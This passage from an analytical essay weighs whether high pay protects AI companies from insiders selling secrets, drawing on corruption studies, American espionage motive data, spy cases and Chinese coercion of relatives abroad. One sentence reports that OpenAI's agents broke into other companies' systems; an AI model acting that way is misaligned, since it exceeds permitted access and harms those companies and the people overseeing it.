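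The formula gives the same result. If p is zero, pL is zero whether L is $5,000 or $50 million, and the price depends only on M, I and K.

A second study, *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003), found that the effect of pay changed as the city's monitoring did. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months of the city's crackdown, then rose but stayed 10 per cent below their original level. In the first phase, when managers could expect the most intense auditing, better-paid managers did not pay lower prices than the others. In the later phase, when auditing was moderate, a manager whose wage was 10 per cent higher paid prices at least 2 per cent lower.

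Pay may have made no difference in the first phase because strict auditing deterred every manager. If even the worst-paid manager's price was higher than any supplier would offer, differences in pay could not affect what the hospitals paid. Once the auditing eased, suppliers could meet some managers' prices but not others', and pay helped to determine which.

In Venezuela, researchers found that hospitals that paid their purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies. Hospital staff estimated the chance of being caught at 31 per cent for graft and 72 per cent for missing work without an excuse, and 40 per cent of hospitals said they had never investigated possible graft. The researchers suspected that some directors and managers were colluding to take money from the hospital through both high salaries and inflated contracts. A high salary can be a sign of favouritism, in which case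 it doesn't indicate how honest the employee is.

Other countries' experiences fit this. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues report that tariff evasion did not change after India raised its customs officials' pay in 1997. Georgia raised police pay drastically as part of a wider police reform, and corruption fell, though it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to pay.

An AI company that wants its salaries to deter theft therefore needs staff to believe that it would catch a thief. The formula multiplies the stake by the chance of capture. An employee who comes to think that this chance is 20 per cent rather than 5 per cent wants nearly five times as much money to take the risk. To get the same result without changing that belief, the company would have to put nearly five times as much at stake.

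### Pay rises that change what people expect

Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in July 2010, partly in the hope of stopping them from taking bribes from drivers. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, uses records from more than 2,100 long-distance lorry trips between 2006 and 2012, on the road from the port of Tema in Ghana to Ouagadougou in Burkina Faso. At each stop the drivers wrote down who had stopped them, how long it took and how much they paid. Only drivers whose papers were in order took part, so the police had no legitimate reason to charge them.

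The researchers compared the Ghanaian police with Ghana's customs officers, who stopped the same lorries but did not get the pay rise, and with officials across the border in Burkina Faso. The rise was meant to reduce bribery, but relative to these two groups the police spent 19 per cent longer at each stop trying to get a bribe, and their bribes grew by 25 to 28 per cent, or about 25 cents. The share of police stops at which the driver paid nothing rose from 10 to 19 per cent, but the police also stopped lorries more often, so the total number of bribes on each trip did not change.

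The increase in the size of police bribes is relative to customs officers, whose own bribes shrank after July 2010, so some of the gap may come from that drop and not from a change among the police. Over longer periods, the two groups' bribes did not follow parallel trends before the reform, and the researchers advise caution about this part of their results. Even so, nothing in the data suggests that doubling salaries made the police take less in bribes. The government did not step up enforcement at the same time, so the officers' risk of dismissal probably changed little.

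Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the pay rise changed the officers' idea of how much money they ought to have. They got this explanation from Kofi, a taxi driver in Accra, who said the higher salary had made policemen "more important" people, who needed the kind of income that important people have. Economists call the income people think they ought to have their reference income. People feel a shortfall below it more sharply than an equal gain above it, and if a pay rise increases their reference income by more than it increases their pay, they can end up feeling poorer than before.

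The most serious objection to the idea that rich people have no use for a bribe is that they compare themselves with even richer people. Kumar earned more than a million dollars a year and still listened when a richer friend told him he was underpaid. Staff at AI companies have plenty of richer colleagues to compare themselves with, and some know people whom Meta tried to hire for sums that few earn in a lifetime.

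Unequal pay may have this effect more widely. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that raising officials' pay could reduce corruption in countries where public salaries were fairly equal, but could increase it where they were very unequal. They measured perceived corruption, and a national civil service is very different from a company. But pay within the leading AI companies is far more unequal than in any civil service, and their contractors earn a small fraction of what staff earn.

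Feeling short of money would not cancel the effect of having a lot to lose, though. If someone below their reference income counts each dollar, gained or lost, as worth two, the bribe becomes twice as attractive, but losing ten years' pay becomes twice as bad. Only the fear of prison and any scruples count for half as much relative to money. The price falls from about $3.8 million to $3.1 million for the person on $1 million, and from $1.4 million to $800,000 for the person on $70,000. Someone held back mainly by conscience, with little risk of capture, would want only about half as much as before.

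### Future income, lawful and unlawful

Becker and Stigler's argument depends on people giving up money now for money later. Niehaus and Sukhtankar tested whether officials think this way, though the future income they studied was stolen. India's rural employment scheme entitles every rural household to up to 100 days' paid work a year, and local officials report how many days people have worked. Officials can report days that nobody worked and keep the wages.

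On 1 May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the daily wage for workers on the scheme from 55 to 70 rupees. The officials' own salaries did not change, but they could now steal more for each day of work they invented, which gave them a reason to invent more days. Because the increase was permanent, it also made the job more valuable to keep, and an official who stole too much risked losing the chance to steal later. Niehaus and Sukhtankar call this the golden goose effect.

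Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared official records from 215 village councils with what a sample of 1,938 households said they had worked and earned. Officials invented more days of work after the daily wage increased. But theft fell on projects that paid workers by output, which the increase did not affect. This makes sense if officials were being more careful to protect their future income. Theft on those projects also fell relative to the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh, where the daily wage had not changed. They roughly calculate that theft rose by 64 per cent less than it would have if the increase had been temporary, but warn that some of their estimates are imprecise.

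The result supports the main assumption behind efficiency wages, that people behave better when they have more future income to protect. It held even though local officials often stay in a post for less than two years. An engineer with four years of unvested shares can expect future income for longer, and with more certainty, than those officials can.

But the same result means that a buyer can use future income too. Once an insider receives regular payments, the bribes as well as the salary make the job worth keeping, so the insider takes more care to avoid being caught but has no more reason to be honest. The KGB paid Ames about four times his salary each year, so by the late 1980s his salary must have been a minor reason to stay at the CIA. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that the officials in Orissa stole between 150 and 1,100 times their wages, so a modest pay rise could hardly have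 mattered to them.

High pay makes it much harder for a buyer to offer an insider several times what they already earn. To give the average OpenAI employee four times their lawful pay, as the KGB did for Ames, a buyer would need to spend about $7 million a year. A state could afford this for a few insiders, but each would have to hide that much money every year.

### Shares that no longer bind their owner

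Salaries and unvested shares deter theft because the employer can withhold them. Once an employee has sold shares, the employer can recover the money only through a legal claim.

Vesting and selling shares reduces how much of an employee's wealth is at risk, but does not make them much richer, because the shares already counted towards their wealth. With a 20 per cent chance of capture, each million dollars that the employee can no longer lose lowers the price by $250,000 in the first version of the formula. The effect can be larger with logarithmic utility. Leaving prison aside, an employee with $10 million who would lose nine-tenths of it wants $7.8 million to take the risk. If the employee has sold shares and would keep half of the $10 million whatever happened, the price falls to $1.9 million.

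The officials in these studies lived on salaries, so none of the research measures this directly. The nearest comparison is the Buenos Aires hospitals, where the premium that purchasing managers earned had no visible effect while their jobs were safe, because nobody was going to take it away. Money from sold shares is just as safe if the company dismisses people quietly and never sues them, but much less safe if it has a record of going to court.

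However, selling shares gives cash to people who might otherwise be rich on paper but short of money. An employee who has sold enough to buy a house and clear their debts has less need of a bribe, even if they also have less to lose.

Employers can rebuild the stake by granting new shares, and a rising share price rebuilds it at no cost to them. A falling price shrinks it: if Anthropic's shares halved, the deterrent value of its staff's unvested stock would halve too, and staff would have nothing to lose on options with an exercise price above the market price. The studies of officials suggest that falls matter more than rises. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues find the evidence on pay cuts more conclusive than the evidence on pay rises. When Romania cut public school teachers' pay by 25 per cent without warning, the exam pass rate rose in public schools compared with private ones, which the researchers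 attributed to bribes.

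## The view that belief, loyalty and grievance matter more than money

Salaries and unvested shares deter only people who weigh them against an offer, and some insiders seem never to have done so. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades because they believed in its revolution, and according to Herbig they took no money. Her data include 24 unpaid spies of this kind. If such people would have spied for nothing whatever they earned, higher pay would not have made them more expensive to recruit.

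The formula for the reservation price subtracts the value an insider places on the buyer's cause, I. Resentment lowers M, the distaste for betrayal, and M is negative for an employee who would enjoy hurting the company. The price reaches zero when the value of the cause and the pleasure of revenge together equal the expected loss from capture plus any remaining scruples. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of capture and no scruples, for the price to reach zero the cause would have to be worth about $1.1 million to the person earning $70,000, $3 million to the person on $1 million and $7.2 million to the person on $3.1 million.

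By this arithmetic, high pay still helps, because it takes a stronger conviction to outweigh a larger loss. The strongest objection is that committed people don't make this calculation. Someone who thinks a policy is doing terrible harm may not consider what her pension is worth, and then no salary would deter her.

### How often belief came first

*Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008), an earlier report from the same PERSEREC database, covers 173 people. Of the 37 who began spying after 1990, 17 acted solely or mainly from divided loyalties, meaning an attachment to another country or cause, and 10 solely or mainly for money. Among those who began before 1990, money was the more common motive, by 77 to 22. The Associated Press (2008) reported that this seemed to overturn the conventional wisdom in intelligence circles that money was by far the strongest motive.

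Of the 37 recent spies in the 2008 report, 8 (22 per cent) acted solely from divided loyalties. The report's summary gives the share as 57 per cent because it counts only the 14 spies who had a single motive.

Herbig's 2017 report reversed the earlier order and put money slightly ahead of divided loyalties. Among 67 people who began spying after 1990, money came first for 25 and divided loyalties for 24.

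| Main or only motive | Began before 1990, 2008 report | Began 1990–2007, 2008 report | Began before 1990, 2017 report | Began 1990–2015, 2017 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 77 | 10 | 77 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 22 | 17 | 28 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 17 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 12 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 136 | 37 | 142 | 67 |

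The recent group gained 30 people between the two reports, and half of them acted mainly for money. This is probably partly because Herbig now counted more kinds of offence, including illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets, in which a commercial motive is likely. Whether belief or money is the more common motive therefore depends partly on who counts as a spy. Someone who steals from an AI company would be closer to the offenders added in 2017 than to the traditional ones.

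The six extra people who began before 1990 are all listed under divided loyalties. Those caught after the 2008 report include the Myerses and Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal who passed documents to Israel between 1979 and 1985. Someone who spies for a cause has no unexplained cash to deposit, which may help explain why these people took so long to find. If so, any count made today understates how often belief is the motive.

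The share of spies motivated by belief also grew mainly because far fewer people spied for money. According to the 2017 figures, nearly five Americans a year began spying mainly for money in the 1980s, and about one a year has done so since 1990. The number who began mainly from divided loyalties fell from 1.3 a year to 0.9, although investigators may not have caught some of the recent ones yet.

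The change in buyers probably explains much of this. In the 1980s three-quarters of American spies sent their information to the Soviet Union or its allies in Eastern Europe, but after 1990 only about 15 per cent sent it to Russia. More than a fifth of the recent group sent it to Central or South America, mostly Cuba. Spies who wanted money had therefore lost their richest regular buyer. AI companies' secrets would interest several rich buyers, so the 1980s, when money was by far the most common motive, may be the better guide to spying at those companies.

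### How researchers decide on a motive

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, built a separate database of 139 Americans officially charged with spying. They found that money was the primary motive in 55.4 per cent of cases, ideology in 23.7 per cent, the wish to please someone in 5.8 per cent and disgruntlement in 2.9 per cent. Herbig's 2008 report has almost the same figure for money, which was the main motive for 57 per cent of those who began spying before 1990. But she found that disgruntlement was the main motive for 12.5 per cent of that group, more than four times Taylor and Snow's share, although the two lists must contain many of the same people. Taylor and Snow classed people who were angry about low pay as disgruntled instead of greedy, which should have made their figure for disgruntlement higher.

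The differences arise because researchers have to judge each person's motives. Herbig's coders read court papers, press reports and books, decided whether each person had one motive or several, and ranked the motives if there were several. She calls this a subjective judgement. Taylor and Snow also relied on public information, so neither study could draw on what the courts and agencies kept secret.

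Confessions are weaker evidence of motive than one might expect. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, because spies who have been caught tend to remember their intentions more generously. Ames said that he had turned to the KGB to pay his debts. In later interviews he said that he cared less about what the money could buy than about its proof that he "was not a failure". Both accounts could be true, but the second is more flattering, and a convicted spy may want to be seen as a wounded man or an idealist rather than as someone who sold his colleagues for money.

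Whether a spy was paid is also an ambiguous sign of motive. Taylor and Snow write that intelligence officers learn to introduce money as early as they can, because a signed receipt looks like a contract and makes the relationship easier to control. Someone who spied out of belief may therefore appear in the record as a paid spy. None of the eleven people in the 2008 report who began spying after 2000 was paid, but the Associated Press noted that five of them had hoped to be.

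Timing can also distort a count, because spies who have not yet been caught are missing from it. Taylor and Snow wrote in 1997 that ideology had almost disappeared as a motive, since they knew of only six Americans who had started spying for it after 1980. At the time, a spy motivated by ideology was working undetected inside the Pentagon's intelligence service.

### Ana Montes and divided loyalties

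Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes in 1984, when she was a graduate student with no secrets to give. It suggested that she look for a job with better access, and she became a Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. She spied for at least sixteen years and, by most accounts, took no payment beyond some expenses.

Her salary at the DIA can't have influenced her decision to spy, because she had decided before she applied for the job. It could only have given her a reason to stop. Colleagues thought her a model employee, though they noticed her scorn for American policy in Latin America. Security officials looked into concerns about her attitudes several times and always decided in her favour. Those decisions are easier to criticise in hindsight, since plenty of loyal analysts must have disliked the same policy.

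The FBI began watching Ana Montes in May 2001 and arrested her that September, sooner than it wanted, because the government feared she would pass on plans for the war in Afghanistan. She had told Cuba how the United States gathered intelligence about the island and how it planned to respond to Cuban actions. She pleaded guilty and received 25 years in prison. At her sentencing she said, "I felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". She said this after her arrest, so it is open to the same doubts as any confession, but her long record of unpaid work for Cuba supports it.

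Tai Shen Kuo's case shows how loyalty to a country of origin can be mixed with other motives. He came to Louisiana from Taiwan in 1972 on a tennis scholarship, became an American citizen and later built a business introducing American companies to Chinese officials. A contact in China asked him for information about American policy, and Kuo found two Defense Department employees who could supply it, James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen. Herbig judges that Kuo acted first for money, then from loyalty to China, then for the thrill.

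His two sources also acted mainly for money. Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, wrote about thirty papers between 1997 and 2008 for $800 to $1,500 each, a total of roughly $24,000 to $45,000. Bergersen also hoped Kuo would make him a partner in a consulting firm.

Unlike Kuo, a naturalised citizen who acted mostly for money, Kadish was born in Connecticut and acted from loyalty. He grew up in British Palestine and took no money from Israel. He told the judge he had thought he was "helping the state of Israel without harming the United States".

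Since 1990, 30 of the 67 people in Herbig's data have had divided loyalties among their motives, and 17 of those 30 were naturalised citizens. These figures don't show how risky naturalised employees are, because the data leave out people who held the same kind of job and never spied, and investigators may look harder at people with ties abroad. Herbig warns against blaming the rise in divided loyalties on naturalised citizens alone, since business and cultural ties to other countries also became more common among offenders born in the United States.

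People can also put loyalty to one person above their duty. Herbig calls this ingratiation, and it made up 6 per cent of all recorded motives in the oldest group and 16 per cent in the most recent. Donald Keyser, a senior State Department official, fell in love with a Taiwanese intelligence officer and summarised policy documents for her. He wrote that she need only ask, on official or personal matters. He kept more than 3,600 classified documents at home, though he denied giving her any, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Nothing in Herbig's account suggests that money motivated him.

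### Charney's theory of injured pride

David Charney, a psychiatrist, goes further and argues that even the spies who took money were driven by something else. In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy* (2010), he describes joining the defence teams of Hanssen, Earl Pitts of the FBI and Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst, after their arrests. He could visit each of them for up to two hours a week over a year. He also studied most of the other known American cases from public sources.

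Charney concluded that a man decides to spy out of "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person". In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, he said this feeling usually coincides with a run of badly timed events. Spying makes the spy feel successful again for a while, but later he feels trapped, lonely and dependent on his handler. Charney and Irvin treat money and ideology as ways to support the spy's opinion of himself, so a bribe would work partly because it shows that somebody values him.

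This would make salary a poor guide to what it costs to recruit someone. A researcher on $3 million a year can feel like a failure if his project has collapsed or his old colleagues have become far richer. Kumar, who let a wealthier friend persuade him that he was underpaid, fits this idea quite well. But pride does not always make an insider cheap. Regan drafted letters to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi asking for $13 million, about $25 million in 2026 dollars, and complained that his pension was small while film stars and athletes made millions. Nobody paid him, and the FBI arrested him in August 2001 as he boarded a flight to Switzerland.

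The evidence for the theory is thin. Charney knew three spies well, all of them caught, and met them while working for their defence. He thinks this made them more open, but it also gave them a reason to tell him a sympathetic story. He did not compare them with people who felt like failures but stayed loyal, and there must be many such people. Since each person defines failure privately, it is also hard to imagine a spy whose life would contradict the theory.

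Of the 173 spies in Herbig's 2008 data, 57 had gone through a crisis such as a divorce, a death or a new relationship in the six to eight months before they started spying. The true share is probably higher than a third, because the sources often leave out people's private lives. Even the true share would mean little unless we also knew how many of their colleagues had been through similar events in the same months.

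Wilder's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2017), a CIA journal article with the same title as Charney and Irvin's, offers a rival explanation. She thinks espionage needs a troubled personality, a crisis and an easy opportunity, and she describes some spies as psychopaths with little capacity for guilt. Her main example is John Walker, who said after his arrest that "money solves everything" and recruited relatives to keep his supply of secrets after he retired. A simpler explanation is that he liked money and had few scruples, though he too may have felt like a failure. Wilder also doubts that anyone can predict who will spy. Investigators arrested only 20 of the millions of people with access in 1984 and 1985, and many loyal employees show the same warning signs.

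### When money and grievance come together

Those who think pay matters can reply that people seldom act on belief or anger alone. Of the 67 people since 1990 in Herbig's 2017 data, 45 had more than one motive. Money was a motive for 37 of them, including 12 who had a different main motive. Disgruntlement was a motive for 22 people in the 1980s but the main one for only five, so it usually accompanied a stronger motive.

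The FBI moved Pitts to New York in 1987 without raising his pay to match the city's prices. He commuted two hours each way, borrowed from his parents and ran up credit-card debts, and within six months he had offered to spy for the KGB. He took about $200,000 over five years, roughly $500,000 in 2026 dollars. He later told a reporter that he had been angry all the time and had wanted to hurt the FBI. Herbig uses him to illustrate disgruntlement but says his anger and his need for money can't be separated. A decent cost-of-living allowance might have dealt with both.

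Money can also replace belief as a spy's motive. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, first passed secrets to Israel out of sympathy for the country. Taylor and Snow write that he was soon attracted by the $30,000 a year he had been promised, about $90,000 in 2026 dollars. Larry Wu-Tai Chin had joined the Communist Party in China in 1942, but the longer he lived in the West, the more he spied to pay for an expensive way of life. Higher salaries might not have stopped either man from starting, but they could have made the later payments less tempting.

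In the formula, a grievance like Pitts's lowers the price but does not necessarily bring it to zero. Suppose the person on $1 million a year would want an extra $1 million to overcome scruples about betraying the company, and the reservation price is therefore $5 million. If a bitter quarrel removes the scruples, the price falls to about $3.8 million. If revenge is also worth $1 million to this person, it falls to $2.5 million, half the original figure.

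However, some evidence counts against the view that better pay prevents spying. Taylor and Snow found that 71 per cent of the enlisted spies in their data acted solely for money, and attributed this to the low wages of junior soldiers and sailors before the pay rises of the early 1980s. But spying for money increased after those rises. In Herbig's data, 30 people began spying mainly for money in the 33 years to 1979, and 47 did in the 1980s alone. The FBI may have caught more of them because its agents often posed as Soviet officers, but the pay rises plainly didn't end the problem.

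### What AI staff believe

No public survey seems to show how many people at AI companies hold beliefs strong enough to affect the price of recruiting them. OpenAI and its rivals hire from all over the world, but nationality does not reveal a person's beliefs. A researcher born in China or Russia may love the country, dislike its government or rarely think about either. Some emigrated to get away from the state that might want to recruit them, in which case I is negative and their price is higher than a colleague's.

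AI companies disagree with one another about whether to publish model weights, and staff may also disagree with their employers about it. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download. Signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic did not sign, and three days later published its own position, which warned of misuse by criminals and authoritarian governments. Nobody has shown how many employees share their company's view.

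A person who thought model weights belonged to everyone would not need a buyer. The nearest case in the espionage data is Matthew Diaz, a US Navy lawyer at Guantanamo Bay, who mailed the names of 550 prisoners to a legal group trying to represent them. He received no money and served six months in jail. But a researcher who wants models to be open has an easy legal alternative, which is to work for a company that publishes them.

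The best evidence of strong convictions among AI staff concerns the dangers of the technology. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

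Signing the statement was lawful, public and hardly a rebellion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and both companies then endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had also said the industry might have to pace development, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems.

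The statement does suggest that some people care about more than their pay. They asked for the means to slow progress, which could reduce the value of the shares that make up most of their wealth. But they gave up nothing by signing that day, and their employers agreed with them. The 28 July list reproduced in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have worried about their jobs, and others may just value their privacy.

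TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* covers a different letter, which called for limits on military uses of AI. The signatories said officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They were taking a position on an ongoing negotiation between their employers and the government, which probably required more courage than joining their chief executives.

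Resigning on principle before one's shares had vested would be stronger evidence, because a typical Anthropic employee who did so might give up several million dollars. But resigning would be open and lawful, whereas a buyer needs an insider who will keep the job and hide what they are doing.

Fear of AI could make a person much harder to bribe. Most buyers would want the secrets to build powerful systems faster, so someone who dreads that outcome would be helping to cause it by selling. Suppose the person on $1 million a year would pay $5 million to prevent a rival from getting the weights. I is then minus $5 million, and the reservation price rises from about $3.8 million to $10 million. No pay rise the company could plausibly offer would raise the price as much.

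Conviction usually makes an insider cheap to recruit for the buyer whose cause they support and expensive for any other. Montes would presumably have refused Moscow's money, and Frederick Hamilton, who gave Ecuador American intercepts in the hope of ending its border dispute with Peru, had no reason to help a government that wanted a war. This protects an employer only if the insider knows who the buyer is. Bergersen believed his information was going to Taiwan, a friendly government, but Kuo was sending it to China.

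## The view that coercion makes price irrelevant

An insider can be willing to help a buyer for nothing out of belief, or out of fear even if she detests the buyer. A researcher who would turn down any sum of money might still copy a file to keep her brother out of prison, and doubling her salary would not reduce the threat to him.

The reservation price formula subtracts K, the harm the insider expects from refusing, from the expected loss from capture. The person earning $3.1 million a year had a price of $9 million without a threat. Their expected loss from capture is $7.2 million, so their price falls to zero if they would pay $7.2 million to be rid of the threat.

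For the person on $70,000, a threat worth about $1.1 million, or 16 years' pay, would be enough. For the person on $3.1 million, it would have to be worth $7.2 million, which is little more than two years' pay. Plenty of people would give up two years' pay to keep a parent out of prison, so on these numbers the best-paid person is the easiest to coerce. This assumes that both would pay the same $5 million to stay out of prison themselves. If people value their own freedom in proportion to their pay, the threat has to be worth 16 years' pay to either of them.

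These sums also assume that the buyer would certainly carry out the threat after a refusal and drop it after an agreement. An insider may doubt both, since, for example, a buyer who gets one file can come back for another. If refusing raises the chance of harm only from 20 to 50 per cent, K is 30 per cent of the harm, and the harm would have to be worth $24 million to cancel the $9 million price.

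### Relatives, blackmail and the first payment

A government can threaten an insider's relatives who live under its control, even if the insider has done nothing wrong. Money offers limited protection, because an employee who can afford to move her parents abroad still needs that government to let them leave. Criminals lack this control but can threaten violence. Microsoft reported in October 2023 that a criminal group it calls Octo Tempest had occasionally used home addresses, relatives' names and physical threats to make company staff hand over their login details.

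Blackmail depends on something the insider wants to hide, such as an affair, a crime or a debt. In 1954 the KGB photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, which was then a crime in Britain. He passed documents to the KGB until his arrest in 1962. The KGB also paid him enough to live well beyond a clerk's salary, so it evidently thought payment was useful even when it had a threat.

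A highly paid employee's unvested shares make her more expensive to bribe, but they also give her more to lose from exposure. If a secret would get her dismissed, a blackmailer's threat to reveal it is worth at least the value of those shares. For the person on $3.1 million a year, with $5 million unvested, such a threat would lower the price from $9 million to $2.75 million.

A first payment gives the buyer a different hold over the person who took it, because the buyer can now expose them. Ames felt after his first deal that he could never step back, so the KGB probably did not need to threaten him, and there is no record that it did.

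Suppose an insider in that position thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the buyer would expose them if they stopped, and the same chance of being caught if they carried on. They risk losing everything either way, so the buyer need not pay for the next delivery. This holds whether the insider stands to lose $5.7 million or $36 million. By this reasoning, high pay can raise the first payment but does little to protect the company afterwards.

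Buyers have good reasons not to carry out a threat to expose an insider, since doing so ends the supply of information and warns the employer. An insider can also limit a buyer's leverage by staying anonymous. Hanssen never told the KGB his name, and there is no record of a reprisal when he broke off contact in 1991.

### How often coercion appears in the record

Coercion was the main or only motive for 5 of the 209 Americans in Herbig's 2017 data, and all five began spying before 1980. It was a lesser motive for another six, bringing the total to 11, or about 5 per cent. Of those 11, seven began before 1980, two in the 1980s and two since 1990.

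Herbig attributes the decline in coercion to the loss of the two most common threats. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, Moscow could no longer threaten the relatives of Americans in Eastern Europe, and as Americans became more accepting of homosexuality, blackmail over it lost its force. This explanation fits the dates only partly, because coercion had already become rare among people who began spying in the 1980s, when the Wall still stood. Herbig also thought terrorists might bring new forms of coercion based on violence.

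The count of coercion cases may be too low. Someone who reports a threat commits no crime and so never enters the data, and someone who gives in once and then leaves the job may never get caught. Researchers who ask why a person began spying can also miss leverage the buyer gained later, as in Ames's case.

The data also cover only Americans. Herbig describes how Tai Shen Kuo used Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese citizen living in the United States, to carry material to Beijing. Kang pleaded guilty, but the database excludes her because of her nationality. She was an intelligence officer, and nothing suggests that anyone coerced her, but the same rule would exclude a Chinese or Russian engineer on a work visa whose family was under threat. AI companies employ many people on work visas, so the data are weakest for some of the staff a foreign government could most easily threaten.

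On the other hand, defendants have good reason to claim coercion, since it is a more sympathetic motive than greed. So few gave convincing accounts of it that it may really be uncommon among Americans.

Buyers may avoid coercion because frightened agents are unreliable. A coerced insider has a reason to delay, hand over poor material or go to the police. Herbig quotes a CIA study which found that skilled handlers try to reassure their spies to keep them spying for as long as possible. A hidden FBI camera in Kuo's rental car recorded him doing this. When Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst, worried aloud that he would go to jail, Kuo promised that he would only take notes from the classified report and tucked a bundle of cash into Bergersen's shirt pocket. This evidence is indirect because it shows how handlers treat willing spies, not how often coerced ones fail.

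Reliability also matters less to some buyers than to others. A researcher explaining a training method under threat could leave out a crucial detail, and the buyer might not notice for months. A buyer who wanted model weights would need the insider only once and could soon tell whether the stolen copy ran.

### China's intelligence law

Much of the present concern is about China, particularly its National Intelligence Law of 2017. Under Article 7, every organisation and citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translated in Tanner, 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). Tanner, an American specialist in Chinese security policy, argues that this moved people's duties from defence to offence. An earlier counterespionage law required citizens to help prevent and stop spying, whereas the new one requires them to help China's own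 intelligence services.

Tanner points out that the law contains no right to refuse. It lets the authorities detain or prosecute anyone who "obstructs" intelligence work, but does not define obstruction or distinguish it from failing to help. Before the government adopted the law, its drafters softened it by removing companies and social groups from the list of those who must assist. Tanner doubts that this gives foreign companies much relief, because officials could still approach their staff as individual citizens.

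Others read the law more narrowly. Gu Bin, of Beijing Foreign Studies University, wrote in the Financial Times that Article 7 does not authorise pre-emptive spying and that intelligence work must be defensive. Jeremy Daum, who runs a website that translates Chinese law, argued in 2024 that it was far from clear that the article required anyone to gather information. He noted that there is no penalty for merely failing to cooperate, and that the intelligence the law describes concerns foreign-linked threats to China's security. But he accepted that people would find it hard to resist a direct request from the security services.

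Even the translations of Article 14 differ on what the intelligence services may ask of citizens. Tanner writes that they may "demand" support, while *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a 2018 paper published by Canada's intelligence service, uses "request".

The legal dispute may matter less than it seems. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a briefing for Sweden's national centre on China, reads the law as covering Chinese citizens abroad. But she thinks it confirmed existing practice and changed little for them, because people already found it difficult to refuse the authorities. A foreign passport doesn't guarantee protection either, since the authorities can put pressure on anyone with family or property in China. They may also dispute a person's foreign citizenship, as they did with Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who they claim has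 become a Chinese citizen again.

If Carlsson is right, K depends on what the insider thinks the authorities could do to a relative or a family home, and hardly at all on the wording of Article 7. Where the insider works matters too. The US government's counterintelligence centre warned that Chinese laws may compel Chinese citizens employed by American companies in China to help with intelligence work (NCSC, 2023). The Chinese police can question those employees directly, but to put pressure on an engineer in San Francisco they would have to threaten someone else.

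### Prosecutions over threats to relatives

American courts have heard detailed evidence of such threats from Operation Fox Hunt, the Chinese government's campaign to bring home people it accuses of crimes, often corruption. In one case, officials wanted a man living in New Jersey to return and face corruption charges.

According to the US Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Private Investigator Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* (2025), Chinese officials threatened in April 2017 to jail the man's sister, who lived in China, to make their 82-year-old father travel to New Jersey. The father had recently had a brain haemorrhage and was so frail that a doctor went with him. Michael McMahon, a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator, followed the father and found the son's address. In September 2018 two men pounded on the son's door and left a note promising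 that his "wife and children will be okay" if he accepted ten years in a Chinese prison.

The man did not go back. McMahon received more than $19,000 for his work and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. Zhu Yong, who had hired him, was sentenced to 24 months, and Congying Zheng, one of the men at the door, to 16 months. Five other defendants are fugitives.

In a second case, Quanzhong An pressured another US resident through the man's adult son. The US Department of Justice's *Leader of Multi-Year 'Operation Fox Hunt' Repatriation Campaign* (2025) describes visits and threats from 2017 until An's arrest in 2022. An told the son that Chinese officials would "keep pestering" him if he could not persuade his father to return to China. An pleaded guilty and received 20 months in prison and about $5 million in penalties. He wanted to improve his standing with the Chinese government to help his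 business interests, which suggests that a state can find people to deliver its threats without paying them much.

Beijing describes Fox Hunt as a pursuit of people who have fled justice and has denied threatening its citizens abroad, according to Newsday.

The two cases are evidence that Chinese officials have been willing to threaten relatives to control someone living in the United States, though neither involved an AI developer or a demand for technical secrets. An engineer who isn't accused of a crime might be a less likely target. But the man in New Jersey was resisting a demand that would have put him in prison for ten years, and someone might have given in if the same officials had asked only for a few documents.

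The cases also show that coercion can take a lot of time and staff and expose the people behind it. The New Jersey operation took about three years, involved a Chinese police officer and a Chinese prosecutor, and ended in public convictions. A threat to jail someone's sister is also much harder to explain away than a refused offer of money, which the buyer can sometimes pass off as a job offer or a consulting fee.

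### Making it safer to report a threat

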